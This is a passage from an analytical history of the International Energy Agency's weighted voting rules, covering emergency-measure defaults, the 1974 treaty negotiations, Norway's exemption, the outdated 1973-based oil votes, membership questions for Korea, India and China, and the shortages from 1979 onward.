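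Only a special majority can overrule the Secretariat on when the measures end, as on when they begin. The measures stop once the Secretariat finds that the shortage has fallen below the threshold, unless a special majority votes to keep them. Until then, they continue unless a special majority votes to end them.

| Situation | What happens if the Board does not act | Vote needed to change it |
|---|---|---|
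| The Secretariat finds a shortage (Article 19) | The measures start | Special majority |
| The Board has already rejected the measures (Article 19) | They stay off | Majority |
| Half the required reserves are gone (Article 20) | No further measures start | Special majority |
| A member wants measures but there is no finding (Article 21) | No measures start | Majority |
| A member proposes measures outside the treaty (Article 22) | No measures start | Unanimity |
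| The Secretariat finds that the shortage has eased (Article 23) | The measures end | Special majority |
| Measures are in force and there is no such finding (Article 24) | They continue | Special majority |

Emergency measures take effect most readily without a vote where the treaty already specifies what each country must do. Governments agreed to the 7% cut and the sharing formula when they joined. If the Board later proposes a measure they had not agreed to, Article 22 lets any one government reject it.

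### The unanimity rule on the IEA's website

The IEA's page about its structure mistakenly gives the activation of emergency measures "specified in the IEP Agreement" as an example of a decision that needs unanimity. Article 22 probably also explains this mistake.

The sentence would be correct with "not" before "specified", so somebody most likely left the word out. The IEA's 1995 decision describes Article 22 in almost the same terms, as covering "emergency measures not specified in the treaty". An archived copy of the IEA's page from December 2020 has the same incorrect sentence, just after a reference to special majorities. Someone has since rewritten the surrounding text but kept the error.

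The writer may instead have been thinking of the agency's actual practice. Members usually respond to shortages with collective actions that they agree among themselves. Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA launches record strategic oil release as Middle East war disrupts supply* reports that all 32 members agreed to the stock release of March 2026. Scott counts the agency's 1991 plan for the Gulf crisis among the decisions that required unanimity, because it created new commitments. But governments agreed these stock releases and other measures for the occasion, whereas the treaty's compulsory cuts and oil sharing follow Article 19. The practice might therefore explain the sentence, but the sentence is still wrong. Few people would have had reason to notice the error, because the agency almost never holds a formal vote.

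## 1974 to 1976: the bargain over votes, Norway's exception and a recorded vote

IEA governments have hardly ever voted under these rules, but they spent much of 1974 negotiating them. The talks began after the US Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, called in December 1973, during the embargo, for an "Energy Action Group" of European countries, North America and Japan. Thirteen governments met in Washington in February 1974, where the United States offered to share some of its own oil in an emergency. France rejected the plan for follow-up talks. The other twelve sent officials to Brussels, five more countries joined them there, and by November the group had drafted the treaty.

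### What the governments wanted

By September 1974 the negotiators had agreed that votes should depend on oil consumption, and that neither the United States nor the European Community should have a veto. Enders, who headed the American working group on the talks, reported this to Kissinger and other senior officials in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the International Energy Review Group Working Group*, and added that turning the principles into voting formulas was "not easy". His account is better evidence than Scott's official history because he wrote it during the talks, while Scott describes the same aim using notes that the agency's staff circulated in 1980 and 1991.

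The United States, the largest consumer, agreed to do without a veto because it wanted a system that others could not easily stop. Enders called the need for a political decision "a fatal weakness of earlier emergency planning", and he valued the promise that members would help any country under a selective embargo, as the United States had just been. His staff calculated that in almost every kind of emergency the country would have more oil with the programme than it could expect without it. If the United States had been given a veto, it would also have been hard to refuse one to the Community.

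Washington probably cared at least as much about the size of the supply loss that would trigger oil sharing as about the votes. The draft set this threshold at 7%, both for a single country and for the group. If other governments reopened the question, Enders was prepared to propose 5% for a single country, so that the United States would bear only about the first 850,000 barrels a day of a loss by itself.

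The founders treated the Community as a possible bloc. Eight of its nine members, all except France, signed the treaty, and they held 49 combined votes between them. The United States held 51. Blocking a decision took 60, so neither side could do it alone. Yet the Community's members do not seem to have worked out a joint position on their votes. The British energy secretary, Eric Varley, told Parliament in December 1974 that no discussions about the voting rights had taken place within the Community, according to Hansard (1974), the official record of debates. The following month he called the rights "an equitable arrangement" that all the participating Community members had accepted (Hansard, 1975).

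This balance did not last, because the founders had relied on the vote numbers of 1974 to limit the Community's power and had not written a rule about blocs. In the 1992 voting table, which Scott reproduces, the Community's twelve members had 66 of the 166 combined votes, one short of what they needed to block by weight. But they were more than half of the 22 countries, so they could already block an ordinary majority by number if they all voted against it. Austria, Finland and Sweden brought another 13 votes when they joined the European Union in 1995, which gave the bloc enough weight as well.

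Japan's main difficulty was with its parliament, the Diet. It wanted the programme to take effect through an OECD decision, so that the government would not have to ask the Diet to approve a treaty. Britain, Ireland and Canada preferred a memorandum of understanding, which they described as morally binding. The United States insisted on a formal international agreement and got one. Enders mentioned no Japanese demand about votes, although Japan would have more votes than any country except the United States.

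The small countries got equal general votes and a veto over new obligations, among other things, but it is harder to establish what they had asked for. According to Scott, the general votes were meant to give members a measure of equality, and the unanimity rule was meant to protect their sovereign authority. Neutral countries also worried that sharing oil with a country under embargo could look like taking its side. Austria, Sweden and Switzerland made declarations about their neutrality when they signed, but they accepted every obligation in the treaty, as the IEA's collected documents show.

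### Using unanimity to escape from unanimity

The founders wanted the OECD's staff and status without its unanimity rule. But to create the agency they needed a decision of the OECD Council, which any OECD member could veto. The obvious risk was a French veto, since France had stayed out of the Brussels talks and hosted the OECD.

The United States responded by giving the Council as little as possible to bargain over. Enders wrote that it had insisted the programme was not negotiable in the OECD. If the Council did not approve the agency promptly, the participants would set up a permanent body elsewhere. The other governments disliked this, but he thought they "probably could be brought along". A French veto would then have kept the agency out of the OECD but not prevented its creation.

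The outcome was uncertain until shortly before the Council met on 15 November 1974. France, Finland and Greece abstained, and all the other members voted in favour. The decision required unanimity, but under the OECD's rules an abstention does not block a decision. France, the government most opposed to the agency, could therefore stay out, and it was content to let the others go ahead.

Some proposals made in the OECD would have brought unanimity back indirectly. Scott lists suggestions to place the agency's staff under the OECD's Secretary-General and to treat its budget like other special OECD budgets, which needed the Council's unanimous approval. Any OECD member, including one outside the agency, could then have blocked the agency's funding. The founders agreed to make the agency's budget formally part of the OECD's, but the Council adopts it if the members who supported it in the Governing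 Board support it again. A majority in the agency therefore kept control of its finances.

### Why they chose oil consumption

Scott gives two reasons for abandoning one vote per country. Members had very different amounts at stake in the agency's decisions, and they differed in what they could have done for themselves without the agency. A large consumer could outbid others for oil or make its own deals with producers, so the rest had more to gain by keeping it in the agency. The second reason, bargaining power, would justify extra votes for a strong country even if a weak one stood to suffer more from a shortage.

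Consumption was also easy to measure. The agency used the latest available figures, excluding bunkers (fuel sold to ships). Zamora (1980), in *Voting in International Economic Organizations*, quotes the political scientists Plano and Riggs, who observed that weighted voting is most common where one measurable criterion relates directly to an organisation's main function. Oil use fits that description well. The International Monetary Fund instead based its quotas on a formula with several economic factors. Zamora also cites L. Randolph, who studied 80 governmental bodies and found that weighted votes and high majorities were most common where a body decided matters vital to its members.

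Votes based on net imports would have followed dependence on foreign supplies more closely than votes based on consumption, but they would have reduced the American share, because the United States still produced most of the oil it used. Votes based on production would have rewarded the countries most likely to have oil to give. Enders reported the choice of consumption as already settled and mentioned no alternative. Consumption suited the United States and excluded no country that used much oil, and this was probably enough for it to be adopted.

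### Norway keeps its oil out of the formula

Norway took part in the talks but did not sign the treaty. It had North Sea oil and expected to be a net exporter for a long time. Enders described "nationalistic tension on oil" there, with the slogan "hands off the North Sea". He thought Norway's absence would be damaging but not fatal, and reported that the country was showing some signs of moving towards membership under continuous American pressure. But by November the Norwegian government had concluded that it could not join as a full member.

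Norway objected to being bound to share its oil. Under the treaty, a formula would have decided how much it had to give up, but its separate agreement with the agency, signed on 7 February 1975 and reprinted by the IEA, leaves the decision to the Norwegian government. If Norway contributes in an emergency, it adds to its normal deliveries whatever oil it can free by restraining consumption or using idle production capacity. A full member has to share its available oil, whatever the source.

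The treaty's chapters on reserves, demand restraint, allocation and activation therefore do not bind Norway. Norway accepted the chapters on market information, oil companies, long-term cooperation, and relations with producers and other consumers. It also pays towards the budget on the same terms as a member.

Norway's three general votes count only in majority decisions outside the emergency chapters. Any other decision binds Norway only if it chooses to join. In return, it gave up the veto that full members have over new obligations, so it cannot stop them from deciding unanimously. The Board left Norway's part in an emergency to be arranged at the time. Norway may lack oil votes simply because it is small, since Greece, with more than twice as many people, has none either.

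Britain also had oil in the North Sea, but it signed the treaty in full. In 1974 it was a large consumer that still imported nearly all its oil, so it could expect to need help before it had much oil to share. Norway had only about four million people and would soon have far more oil than they could use, so for Norway the sharing system was mostly a promise to help others.

More votes would hardly have solved Norway's problem. Even if the founders had based votes on production as well as consumption, Norway would still have needed the support of most other members to stop the sharing. It wanted an exemption, and a weighted vote is a poor substitute for one when the treaty is designed to let sharing go ahead despite objections. The other members had good reason to treat the exemption as a special case. If every country with spare oil could decide for itself whether to share, the formula would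 bind mainly the countries that had none. When the Board approved the agreement with Norway, it endorsed its chairman's statement that nobody could invoke the agreement as a precedent.

In practice Norway has behaved much like a member. At first it announced its agreement to emergency decisions one at a time, in footnotes to the Board's conclusions. This was awkward for both sides, and the Secretariat began to assume that Norway agreed unless it objected. Norwegians have chaired committees, and Norway joined the agency's response to the Gulf crisis of 1991. Scott calls it "a Member in all but name". But Norway made these contributions voluntarily and when nobody had activated the sharing system, so they are weak evidence of what it would do if the members needed a large part of its oil.

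### Italy loses a vote

The Governing Board once recorded a majority vote on the emergency system itself. On 20 and 21 May 1976 it completed the Emergency Management Manual, which sets out how the agency would run oil sharing. A footnote to one paragraph of the Board's conclusions, reproduced by Scott, records that every participating country voted for that paragraph except Italy, which opposed it, and New Zealand, which entered a *réserve d'attente*, meaning it held its position open for the time being. Norway did not vote because of its special status, and no country is listed as abstaining.

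The Board approved the finished manual in a separate paragraph, so Italy may have objected to only part of it. The footnote gives no reason for Italy's opposition, but it does name the articles under which the Board acted. One of them, Article 6 of the treaty, lets a majority settle the practical procedures for allocating oil, including the role of oil companies. The treaty set out how much oil each country should receive, but not how companies would report their cargoes or how the agency would redirect them. The sharing system would have been hard to run if Italy had followed different procedures from everyone else.

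The Board treated the paragraph as a procedure for carrying out an existing duty, so it needed only a majority and bound Italy once it passed. If the Board had classified it as a new obligation, it would have needed unanimity, and Italy could have vetoed it. That difference is probably why the footnote cites the articles so exactly. The Board may also have recorded the vote simply because Italy wanted its opposition on paper. Scott says that in the early years the Board sometimes noted a country's vote or abstention at that country's request.

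The oil votes made no difference to the result. Italy had nine combined votes, far short of the roughly 60 needed to block a decision, and it would have lost just as clearly with one vote per country. The vote showed that members were willing to overrule one of the larger European countries on a matter of emergency procedure, which the OECD's unanimity rule would not have allowed.

### How the agency decides without counting

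In the agency's first year or so, the chairman sometimes asked each country in turn how it voted. Scott writes that the chairman stopped once he sensed that enough members were in favour. This saved time and spared the remaining opponents from having to declare their position. Because these counts were incomplete, nobody can reconstruct the final margins or tell whether the oil votes ever decided the result.

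The Board soon gave up even these partial counts. It has always adopted its agendas and elected its chair by consensus, although a majority would be enough for either. A government that dislikes a proposal can let it through without demanding a vote, and the decision still counts as a consensus. Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA organization reflects autonomy, member consensus* (1999) describes the same practice 25 years after the founding.

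Members had a particular reason to avoid contested votes, because a series of them could make governments and companies less confident that members would cooperate. The agency depends on that confidence, since it might have to redirect oil within weeks. Any member can still demand a vote, but it risks blame for spoiling a practice that the others value.

When members disree, Scott says, the Board's response depends on the vote that the treaty would require. If a majority is enough and the opponents are too few to block the proposal, the other members persuade them to accept it. If the opponents could block it, the Board looks for a compromise and otherwise postpones or drops the proposal. Where the treaty requires unanimity, the Board has to win over or exempt every opponent. The chairman therefore needs to know roughly how a vote would go, even though he does not hold one.

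In December 1993, for example, Australia, Canada and New Zealand said they could not accept the Board's proposed budget for 1994. The chairman reminded the meeting that a majority could adopt the budget and said that the required majority supported it. The Board recorded it as adopted "by majority" without asking each country for its vote. The three opponents had 15 combined votes, far too few to block the budget, so a formal count would not have changed the result. Under a unanimity rule, any one of them could have held up the budget.

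### Whether the unused votes matter

Keohane, a political scientist who studied the agency's first years, concluded in *The international energy agency* (1978) that power mattered more than procedure. He found that governments made the major decisions by bargaining with one another, and that the United States had the most influence. In his account, a core group that included the United States, Germany and the agency's own Secretariat dominated its politics. States bargained less over how to carry out the policies. Officials in the Secretariat and in national ministries often formed alliances across borders while the agency reviewed each country's record.

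Keohane had unusually good access to the agency. In November 1977 he interviewed ten IEA officials, including the executive director. The agency also let him read records of Board meetings on condition that he did not cite them, so readers cannot check much of his evidence. The national officials he lists as interviewees were all American, and they may have been more aware of their own government's influence than of other governments' influence.

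Keohane's core group fits the voting table badly. It includes Germany, which had 11 combined votes in 1974, but not Japan, which had 18 and would have ranked second in influence if influence had followed votes. It also includes the Secretariat, which has no votes.

Keohane's two examples of major decisions are the emergency system and a minimum price for imported oil. Governments designed most of the emergency system in Brussels, before the agency or its votes existed. The minimum price followed a speech by Kissinger in February 1975. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, the Board agreed in March to set a common price below which members would not let imported oil be sold at home. This was meant to protect investors in other kinds of energy from a fall in oil prices. Scott explained in his 1980 speech that the commitment became legally binding in January 1976, under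 the Board's power to create new obligations by unanimous agreement.

Weighted votes did not apply in either case, so the United States could not have used its 51 votes to get these results. This supports Keohane's view that American influence had other sources, but it does not show whether weighted votes matter in decisions where they do apply.

There is a respectable case that formal voting rules matter even when members decide by consensus. Zamora quotes the legal scholar H. Schermers, who wrote that consensus is "strongly influenced by the legal rules on voting". Zamora argues that members can safely decide by consensus because the formal rules protect their vital interests if it breaks down. But he also quotes an earlier writer, McIntyre, who warned about "invisible weighting". McIntyre thought that the states with the largest interests have influence beyond their votes under any voting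 rule. A powerful country may therefore get its way in a consensus because of that influence, and people may wrongly attribute the outcome to its formal votes.

Comparing what happened to countries that objected can help separate these views. Italy in 1976 and the three opponents of the 1994 budget lost on matters that needed only a majority. Canada and Australia objected to a chapter of the long-term energy programme, which needed unanimity, and the Board exempted them. Canada is the most useful case because it also opposed the 1994 budget. It had a similar share of the votes each time, but it won an exemption when it had a veto and lost when it did not. This is what one would expect if the formal rules still shaped a consensus, though with so few cases the evidence is only suggestive.

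These cases show how a majority rule differs from unanimity, but they are not evidence about the oil votes. No known decision of the Board depended on those votes. Scott, who takes the voting rules seriously, doubts that updating the oil votes would have changed any decision the Board had made.

A better test would be a proposal that needed only a majority and that the United States alone opposed. In 1974 the other 15 members had 97 combined votes and needed 89, so they could have passed it. If they did, or if the United States gave way because it knew they could, the formal rule was restraining the strongest member. If they repeatedly dropped proposals they had the votes to pass, Keohane's account would look much stronger.

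Small changes in the voting table would make another good test, because they can change who can block a decision without changing who is powerful. New Zealand's arrival in 1975 added three general votes. If the oil votes stayed the same, the number needed to block rose from 60 to 61, and the United States and Britain, with exactly 60 between them, could no longer block a decision together. New Zealand's arrival would hardly have weakened either country in other ways, so if proposals that both opposed began to pass afterwards, the change in votes would be the most likely explanation.

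The Board's records could help with both tests. The agency checked Keohane's manuscript for confidential information about the positions of particular countries, so the records he read evidently contained some. But a government that expects to lose may never raise its objection in the Board, and the minutes would then show agreement. To find these cases, a researcher would also need internal government papers, such as Enders's memorandum, that show what a country wanted before it knew what it could get.

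## Korea's single oil vote: how the weights are revised

South Korea uses about four-fifths as much oil as Japan but has one oil vote to Japan's 14. The voting table still follows oil consumption in 1973, when Korea used little oil and did not belong to the agency. The treaty requires members to review the votes every year, but any change must be unanimous. In practice, members have reallocated oil votes only to make room for new members.

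### How far the votes have drifted

The table below compares the 2022 oil votes with a new division of the same 100 votes based on 2023 consumption. The consumption figures are rounded and close to those in the Energy Institute's annual *Statistical Review of World Energy*. The 30 countries in the voting table together used roughly 44 million barrels a day. Korea used about 2.8 million, or 6.4% of the total, so it would get six votes.

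| Country | Oil votes in 2022 | Consumption, million barrels a day | Share of the group | Oil votes in a fresh division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 42 | 19.0 | 43.2% | 43 |
| Japan | 14 | 3.4 | 7.7% | 8 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2.8 | 6.4% | 6 |
| Canada | 4 | 2.4 | 5.5% | 5 |
| Germany | 7 | 2.0 | 4.5% | 5 |
| United Kingdom | 5 | 1.4 | 3.2% | 3 |

Korea uses twice as much oil as Britain but has only one oil vote, a fifth of Britain's total. The group total used here is an estimate, so an official recalculation might give some countries one vote more or fewer, but that would not close the gap between Korea's vote and its consumption.

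If the votes were divided again, Korea's combined votes would rise from 4 to 9 and Japan's would fall from 17 to 11. The United States would gain one vote but would need at least four partners to block a majority, up from three now. The United States, Japan, Korea and Canada would together hold 74 combined votes, three short of the 77 needed.

The outdated votes matter most where a member's burden depends on its current consumption. Under the sharing system, Korea would have to cut consumption as a large user, but it would have only one oil vote on the measures. The single vote harms Korea less in a collective action, because Korea can veto the action like any other member.

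### Why the annual review changes so little

Three paragraphs of Article 62 govern changes to the votes. When a country joins or leaves, paragraph 5 requires the Governing Board to decide on the necessary redistribution and lets it reset the majorities. Paragraph 6 requires the annual review, after which the Board can change the votes because a member's share of oil consumption has changed "or for any other reason". Changes under either paragraph require unanimity. Under paragraph 7, any change must follow the concepts behind the existing rules, which probably excludes votes based on, say, population.

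A country that would lose votes can therefore block a revision, which leaves the old table in force. Japan would lose about six votes if the votes were divided again, more than any other country in the comparison. Countries that would gain votes have no comparable power, because their vetoes can only block a revision.

The Board came closest to updating the votes in 1996. Bamberger, the IEA's legal counsel at the time, describes the episode in *Supplement to Volumes I, II & III* (2004), the fourth volume of the agency's official history. In the early 1990s, a member that he does not name had pointed out that paragraph 5 called for a recalculation whenever a country joined, and had proposed that the Board do one at the next accession. Hungary was about to join, so the Secretariat studied how to recalculate the votes.

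The Secretariat recommended replacing the 1973 consumption figures with the most recent suitable data, averaged over three calendar years so that one unusual year would not shift votes. The base period would move forward over time. For Hungary's accession, it would have been 1992 to 1994. In October 1996 the Board decided against the recommendation.

Some members asked whether votes could instead reward good energy practices, such as efficiency savings, without an amendment to the treaty. The treaty's preamble commits members to conserving energy, but if votes followed current consumption, a country that saved oil would lose votes to one that burned more. In addition to the general votes and oil votes, one delegation proposed a third kind, based on a country's energy consumption relative to its population or economic output.

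A task force reported in April 1997 that reliable data existed but would not measure efficiency. Exchange rates distort the ratio of energy use to economic output, and energy use per person depends heavily on wealth. Both ratios also reflect how people live, including their housing and how far they travel. A figure for one year shows little about improvement, and using the ratios could even penalise a country for diversifying its energy sources.

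These are good objections to efficiency votes, but they don't justify using oil figures from 1973. The agency had recent consumption data that the Secretariat thought good enough. By looking for a better measure, the Board put off deciding about the one it had. In June 1999 the Secretariat reported that it still had no meaningful indicator. The Board agreed to separate the revision of the votes from its next invitation, to the Czech Republic, and to calculate the oil votes for that accession from the 1973 data.

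Leaving the base year alone spares members a yearly argument over votes that they hardly ever count, and it prevents them from gaining votes by using more oil. But a government that benefits from the old figures can make the same argument in good faith or bad, and Bamberger does not record which members opposed the change or why. Under the unanimity rule, a single objection could have kept the table unchanged, but the rule does not show that Japan, or any other particular country, objected.

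### Korea joins with one vote

Korea raised the problem again in 2001, when the Board was inviting it to join. Korea's economy had grown so much since 1973 that, as Bamberger notes, the choice of data would make a substantial difference to its votes. At Korea's request, the Board agreed to resume considering the question under the annual review.

Korea joined in 2002 with one oil vote. Bamberger does not say how that number was calculated, but the Board had been using 1973 data for new members, and a single vote is hard to explain on any recent figures. The review that Korea had asked for gained it no votes, and it still had one in the treaty texts of November 2007, February 2018 and February 2022.

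Korea had little bargaining power before it joined, because it had no vote in the Board. Membership gave it a veto over every later redistribution, since each needed unanimity. It could have refused to approve new members' votes until the others updated Korea's, but that would have held up countries that had no part in the dispute. Because the later tables were adopted, Korea must have voted for them or abstained.

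### How new members change the table

A new member gets three general votes and may also receive oil votes, which must come from the other members. The Board has to reset the number of general votes each special majority requires.

The table shows these changes from the founding treaty, as printed in the United Nations Treaty Series (1977), to 2022. The figures for 2002 are from Bamberger. The last two columns convert the required general votes into numbers of countries.

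| Year of text | Countries | US oil votes | Japan | Germany | Korea | Hungary | Countries needed to stop the group measures | Countries needed to refuse help to one member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 16 | 48 | 15 | 8 | – | – | 12 | 14 |
| 2002 | 25 | 43 | 14 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 19 | 22 |
| 2007 | 26 | 43 | 14 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 23 |
| 2018 | 29 | 42 | 14 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 22 | 26 |
| 2022 | 30 | 42 | 14 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 23 | 27 |

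Between 1974 and 2022 the original members gave up 13 oil votes. The United States lost six, and Japan, Canada, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom, Belgium and the Netherlands lost one each. Of the countries that joined later, France has six oil votes, Mexico has two, and Australia, the Czech Republic, Finland, Korea and Poland have one each.

No country has more oil votes in any of these texts than in an earlier one. A fixed base year produces this pattern, because each new member's 1973 consumption enlarges the group's total and reduces every other member's share. If the Board had updated the figures, some existing members would have gained votes.

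Slovakia appears in the 2007 text and Lithuania in the 2022 text, both with no oil votes, and their joining did not change any other country's oil votes. Estonia, Poland and Mexico joined between 2007 and 2018. Mexico received two oil votes and Poland one, while the United States, Germany and Hungary each lost one. CleanTechnica's *Mexico Becomes 30th International Energy Agency Member Country* (2018) dates Mexico's entry to 17 February 2018, which is also the date of the 2018 text.

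Hungary's loss was probably due to rounding. Suppose a country used 0.52% of the group's oil in 1973, which rounds up to one vote. If new members increase the group's total by 5%, the country's share falls to just under 0.5% and it loses the vote, regardless of how its consumption has changed since.

The Board has found it much easier to redistribute votes when a country joins than at an annual review, although both need unanimity. By the time a country joins, the existing members have already agreed that they want it, and it cannot take part in weighted decisions until they give it votes. They also usually lose little themselves. A review has no such deadline, and they could lose more.

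The Board has kept one special majority at about three-quarters of the countries and the other at all but three. When the Czech Republic and Korea were about to join, the Secretariat warned that further "substantial" growth in membership might require changing the second to all but four. No member had asked for a change when Bamberger wrote in 2004.

A member's departure could be harder to manage. According to E&E News' *US succeeds in erasing climate from global energy body’s priorities*, the United States threatened to leave the agency if it kept its focus on climate change. The threat came before the February 2026 ministers' meeting, and the chair's summary of that meeting mentioned climate change only once. If the threat caused this, the United States achieved it without using its oil votes.

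If the United States had left, the other members would have had to agree unanimously on how to redistribute its 42 oil votes. If they had scaled up their existing votes to total 100, Japan would have had 24 and Korea two. If they had instead divided all 100 votes by consumption in 2023, Japan would have had about 14 and Korea 11. The treaty requires a year's notice of withdrawal, which would give members time to negotiate, but it does not specify what happens if they fail to agree.

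### China and India

China and India have no oil votes. China uses about 16.5 million barrels of oil a day and India about 5.5 million, so each uses more than any IEA member except the United States. Neither can currently join, because Article 71 opens the treaty only to OECD members and, under a separate provision, the European Communities.

The members would have to amend Article 71 unanimously to admit a country outside the OECD, and some might need their parliaments' approval. Otherwise, the country has to join the OECD too. Bamberger writes that Hungary, the Czech Republic and Korea began talks with the IEA before they entered the OECD and negotiated with both at once. When Russia showed interest in 2003, the Board agreed to address its membership once the OECD had accepted Russia.

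For many years the agency offered large non-member countries cooperation without membership. It signed a memorandum on energy policy with China in 1996 and a declaration of cooperation with India in 1998, neither legally binding. A status between cooperation and full membership has proved difficult to design. Mexico decided against membership in 1999 and asked for a closer affiliation instead, but by the end of 2003 the two sides had not agreed on terms. Mexico eventually joined as a full member.

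India became an association country in 2017 and applied for full membership in October 2023, according to Energy Monitor. In February 2024, the IEA (2024) announced that its ministers had agreed to start discussing the request. Two years later, India still had no invitation to join. The chair's summary of the 2026 meeting (IEA, 2026) welcomed "recent developments in India's membership discussions" without saying what they were. It also welcomed steps by Colombia, Brazil and Vietnam towards closer cooperation, but mentioned none by China.

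Brazil, also outside the OECD, has got further than India. Ministers unanimously agreed in February 2026 to start its formal accession process (IEA, 2026). Brazil must meet the agency's requirements on oil stocks, emergency measures and data. It has been negotiating OECD membership since 2022, so it may be able to follow Korea's route.

The IEA says the "IEA Family" accounts for more than 80% of global energy use, up from less than 40% ten years earlier. Much of this growth came from association countries, which have no votes and no duty to share oil.

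India would also have to meet the IEA's requirement to hold oil. Business Today's *India mulls national reserve policy to raise crude storage capacity* (2026) reported in June that the government and state-run oil companies were aiming to raise reserves from 74 days to between 100 and 150. Only oil in storage counts towards the requirement, so new tanks would help India qualify only once it had filled them.

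If India joined, the Board could hardly keep avoiding the question of which base year to use. India used only about half a million barrels a day in 1973, which would probably earn it one oil vote. On recent consumption it would get about 11, more than any member except the United States. China would probably get two or three votes on the 1973 figures. If both countries joined and the Board used recent data, China would get about 25 votes, India eight and the United States 29.

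The United States would lose almost no votes if only the existing members' votes were updated, but it would lose about 13 oil votes if China and India joined on current figures, and it can veto the new table of votes. China and India would have little reason to accept a duty to share oil as two of the world's largest users if they received only as many votes as small users.

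## 1979 to 2022: shortages met without the sharing system

From 1979 to 2022 the Secretariat never found that a shortage had reached a treaty threshold, so the sharing system never started and the Governing Board never had to decide whether to stop it. Governments instead met each shortage with measures they had to agree on first, a step the founders had wanted to avoid.

### The shortfall of 1979

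Strikes and political unrest almost stopped Iran's oil exports in December 1978. According to Scott's IEA history, the executive director asked companies and governments for detailed supply data. By March 1979 the Secretariat had concluded that the loss was too small to meet the group trigger, although some members had individually lost more than 7%.

The Board feared that supply would fall 2 million barrels a day short of demand that year. This was about 5% of members' consumption, below the group trigger of 7%, or roughly 2.8 million barrels a day. In early March the Board agreed that members would cut their demand by 2 million barrels a day. In the text, reprinted by the IEA, governments expressed their "firm political determination" to carry out the cut but made no legally binding commitment. The target applied to the group as a whole, and each government chose its own methods. Scott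 thinks this weakened the action considerably, because no government had to answer for a particular number of barrels.

By the end of 1979 oil cost between $25 and $30 a barrel, about twice as much as in January. GAO's *Unresolved Issues Remain Concerning U.S. Participation in the International Energy Agency* (1981) put the rise in prices from the Iranian crisis at 160%. Buyers who feared worse shortages had bid for oil to store, so prices rose far more than the missing barrels alone would explain. The treaty's thresholds depend only on the volume of oil lost, so a price rise cannot trigger the sharing system, however damaging it is.

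### Sweden asks for help

In May 1979 Sweden, whose shortfall was above 7%, asked the Board to activate the single-country trigger. Scott, writing in 1994, calls this the only formal request any member had made. Sweden did not have enough support, and the Board told the Secretariat to examine the case further and consult oil companies.

The Secretariat blamed Sweden's shortage on a severe winter, technical problems, reduced deliveries from the Soviet Union and price controls. If the controls kept Swedish prices below those in other countries, companies had a reason to sell their oil elsewhere. The other members may have been reluctant to give up oil to cover a shortage that Sweden had partly caused. In June several large oil companies said they would consider helping. The causes of the shortage soon began to ease, and the Board never activated the trigger.

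Sweden needed a majority because the Secretariat had made no finding. If it had made one, two allies would have been enough to keep the help in force.

Ulf Lantzke's letter of June 1980 on qualifying shortages gives some idea of the staff's reasoning. The treaty applies when a country "sustains" a loss, and Lantzke took this to mean a prolonged loss. In a 1978 test, oil sharing appeared to need about three months to bring supplies into balance. If the agency stopped sooner, some countries could be left with oil they no longer wanted. Lantzke acknowledged in a footnote that one government thought other interpretations were possible. His letter excluded ordinary operating difficulties and shortages that would soon end. This exclusion closely fits Sweden's case, which may well have influenced the letter.

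### Informal sharing in 1980

War between Iraq and Iran removed about 4 million barrels a day from the market in the autumn of 1980. Members had large stocks this time, and in October they agreed to draw on them and to urge companies not to make abnormal purchases. But by December some oil was selling for about $40 a barrel. Ministers then agreed on measures that the Secretariat expected to cut members' demand on the world market by about a tenth in the first quarter of 1981.

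They also set up a procedure for helping individual countries. The Secretariat would work out how much oil each country would have if members divided their total supply roughly in proportion to normal consumption, with some allowance for current needs. If a country fell seriously short, the executive director would propose possible sources of oil to the governments concerned. Nobody had to make a finding, and the Board did not have to vote on each case.

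GAO called this an informal sharing system and warned that it might supplant the single-country trigger. It also questioned whether American law covered the arrangement, since Congress had assumed that international sharing would begin only at 7%. The US State and Energy departments disagreed with GAO's description. But according to Scott, ministers explicitly recognised that one purpose of their measures was to keep members out of situations that would justify using the single-country trigger.

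Turkey ran short of oil that winter because of financial difficulties, low stocks and a closed pipeline. The agency began looking for help but had not found a solution when more oil reached Turkey by pipeline in January 1981.

By then the worst of the wider crisis was over too. Scott quotes Daniel Badger and Robert Belgrave, whose 1982 study of the episode found that companies would probably have run down their stocks without being asked. Business was slack, and high interest rates made it expensive to store oil. Badger and Belgrave still gave governments considerable credit for not bidding against each other and for showing they were ready to release their compulsory reserves.

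### A procedure for releasing stocks

Members had now seen that a loss of oil supply well below 7% could do serious economic damage. In December 1981 the Board adopted a decision requiring it to meet promptly if a disruption threatened such damage. The decision listed possible responses, such as lower consumption, switching to other fuels and drawing on stocks, but did not commit members to any of them in advance.

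A second decision, in July 1984, set out how members would agree on a release of stocks:

1. The Board's chairman determines that the world is losing, or is about to lose, a significant amount of oil that spare production cannot replace, and calls a meeting.
2. Countries that can contribute stocks discuss how much oil to release, for how long, and how much each will provide.
3. The Board takes these plans into account and decides on the overall response. Countries that do not release stocks are expected to help in another way, such as by cutting consumption.

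The decision applies to any significant loss of world supply, whether or not it reaches 7%. The Department of Energy's *Voluntary Agreement and Plan of Action to Implement the International Energy Program* (1998) says the IEA adopted the decision at American urging. The United States also sought the Board's 1995 decision to consider stock releases before oil sharing.

Governments can agree on a stock release much more easily than on oil sharing. A country that shares oil has less for its own consumers. A release adds oil to the market, and every importer benefits if it holds down the price. Governments have also already paid for the stocks. However, the process no longer starts by default. Scott acknowledges that the 1984 procedure in effect requires a political decision, but he thinks the members' commitment to contribute and the continued existence of the sharing system partly make up for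 this.

### Whether the oil votes count

The 1984 decision calls for the countries releasing stocks to reach "a consensus" on what each will do "by national decision", and it does not mention votes. A majority therefore cannot use this procedure to order a government to open its reserves.

Under the treaty, the result is much the same if the Board wants to make a release binding. Members have agreed to hold reserves and follow the sharing formula, but not to sell a particular amount of oil whenever the Board asks. A binding release outside the sharing system is therefore a new obligation, which requires unanimity, so the oil votes don't affect the decision.

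The oil votes could still matter if the Board only wanted to recommend a release, because recommendations need just a majority. But governments that voted against the recommendation could ignore it, so winning the vote would not produce any oil from them.

### The Gulf war plan of 1991

Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990, and the United Nations embargo that followed, removed 4.3 million barrels a day from the market. About two-thirds of this had gone to IEA countries, so their direct loss was probably around 8% of their consumption. This loss did not trigger the sharing system, because stocks were high and other producers, especially Saudi Arabia and Venezuela, raised their output.

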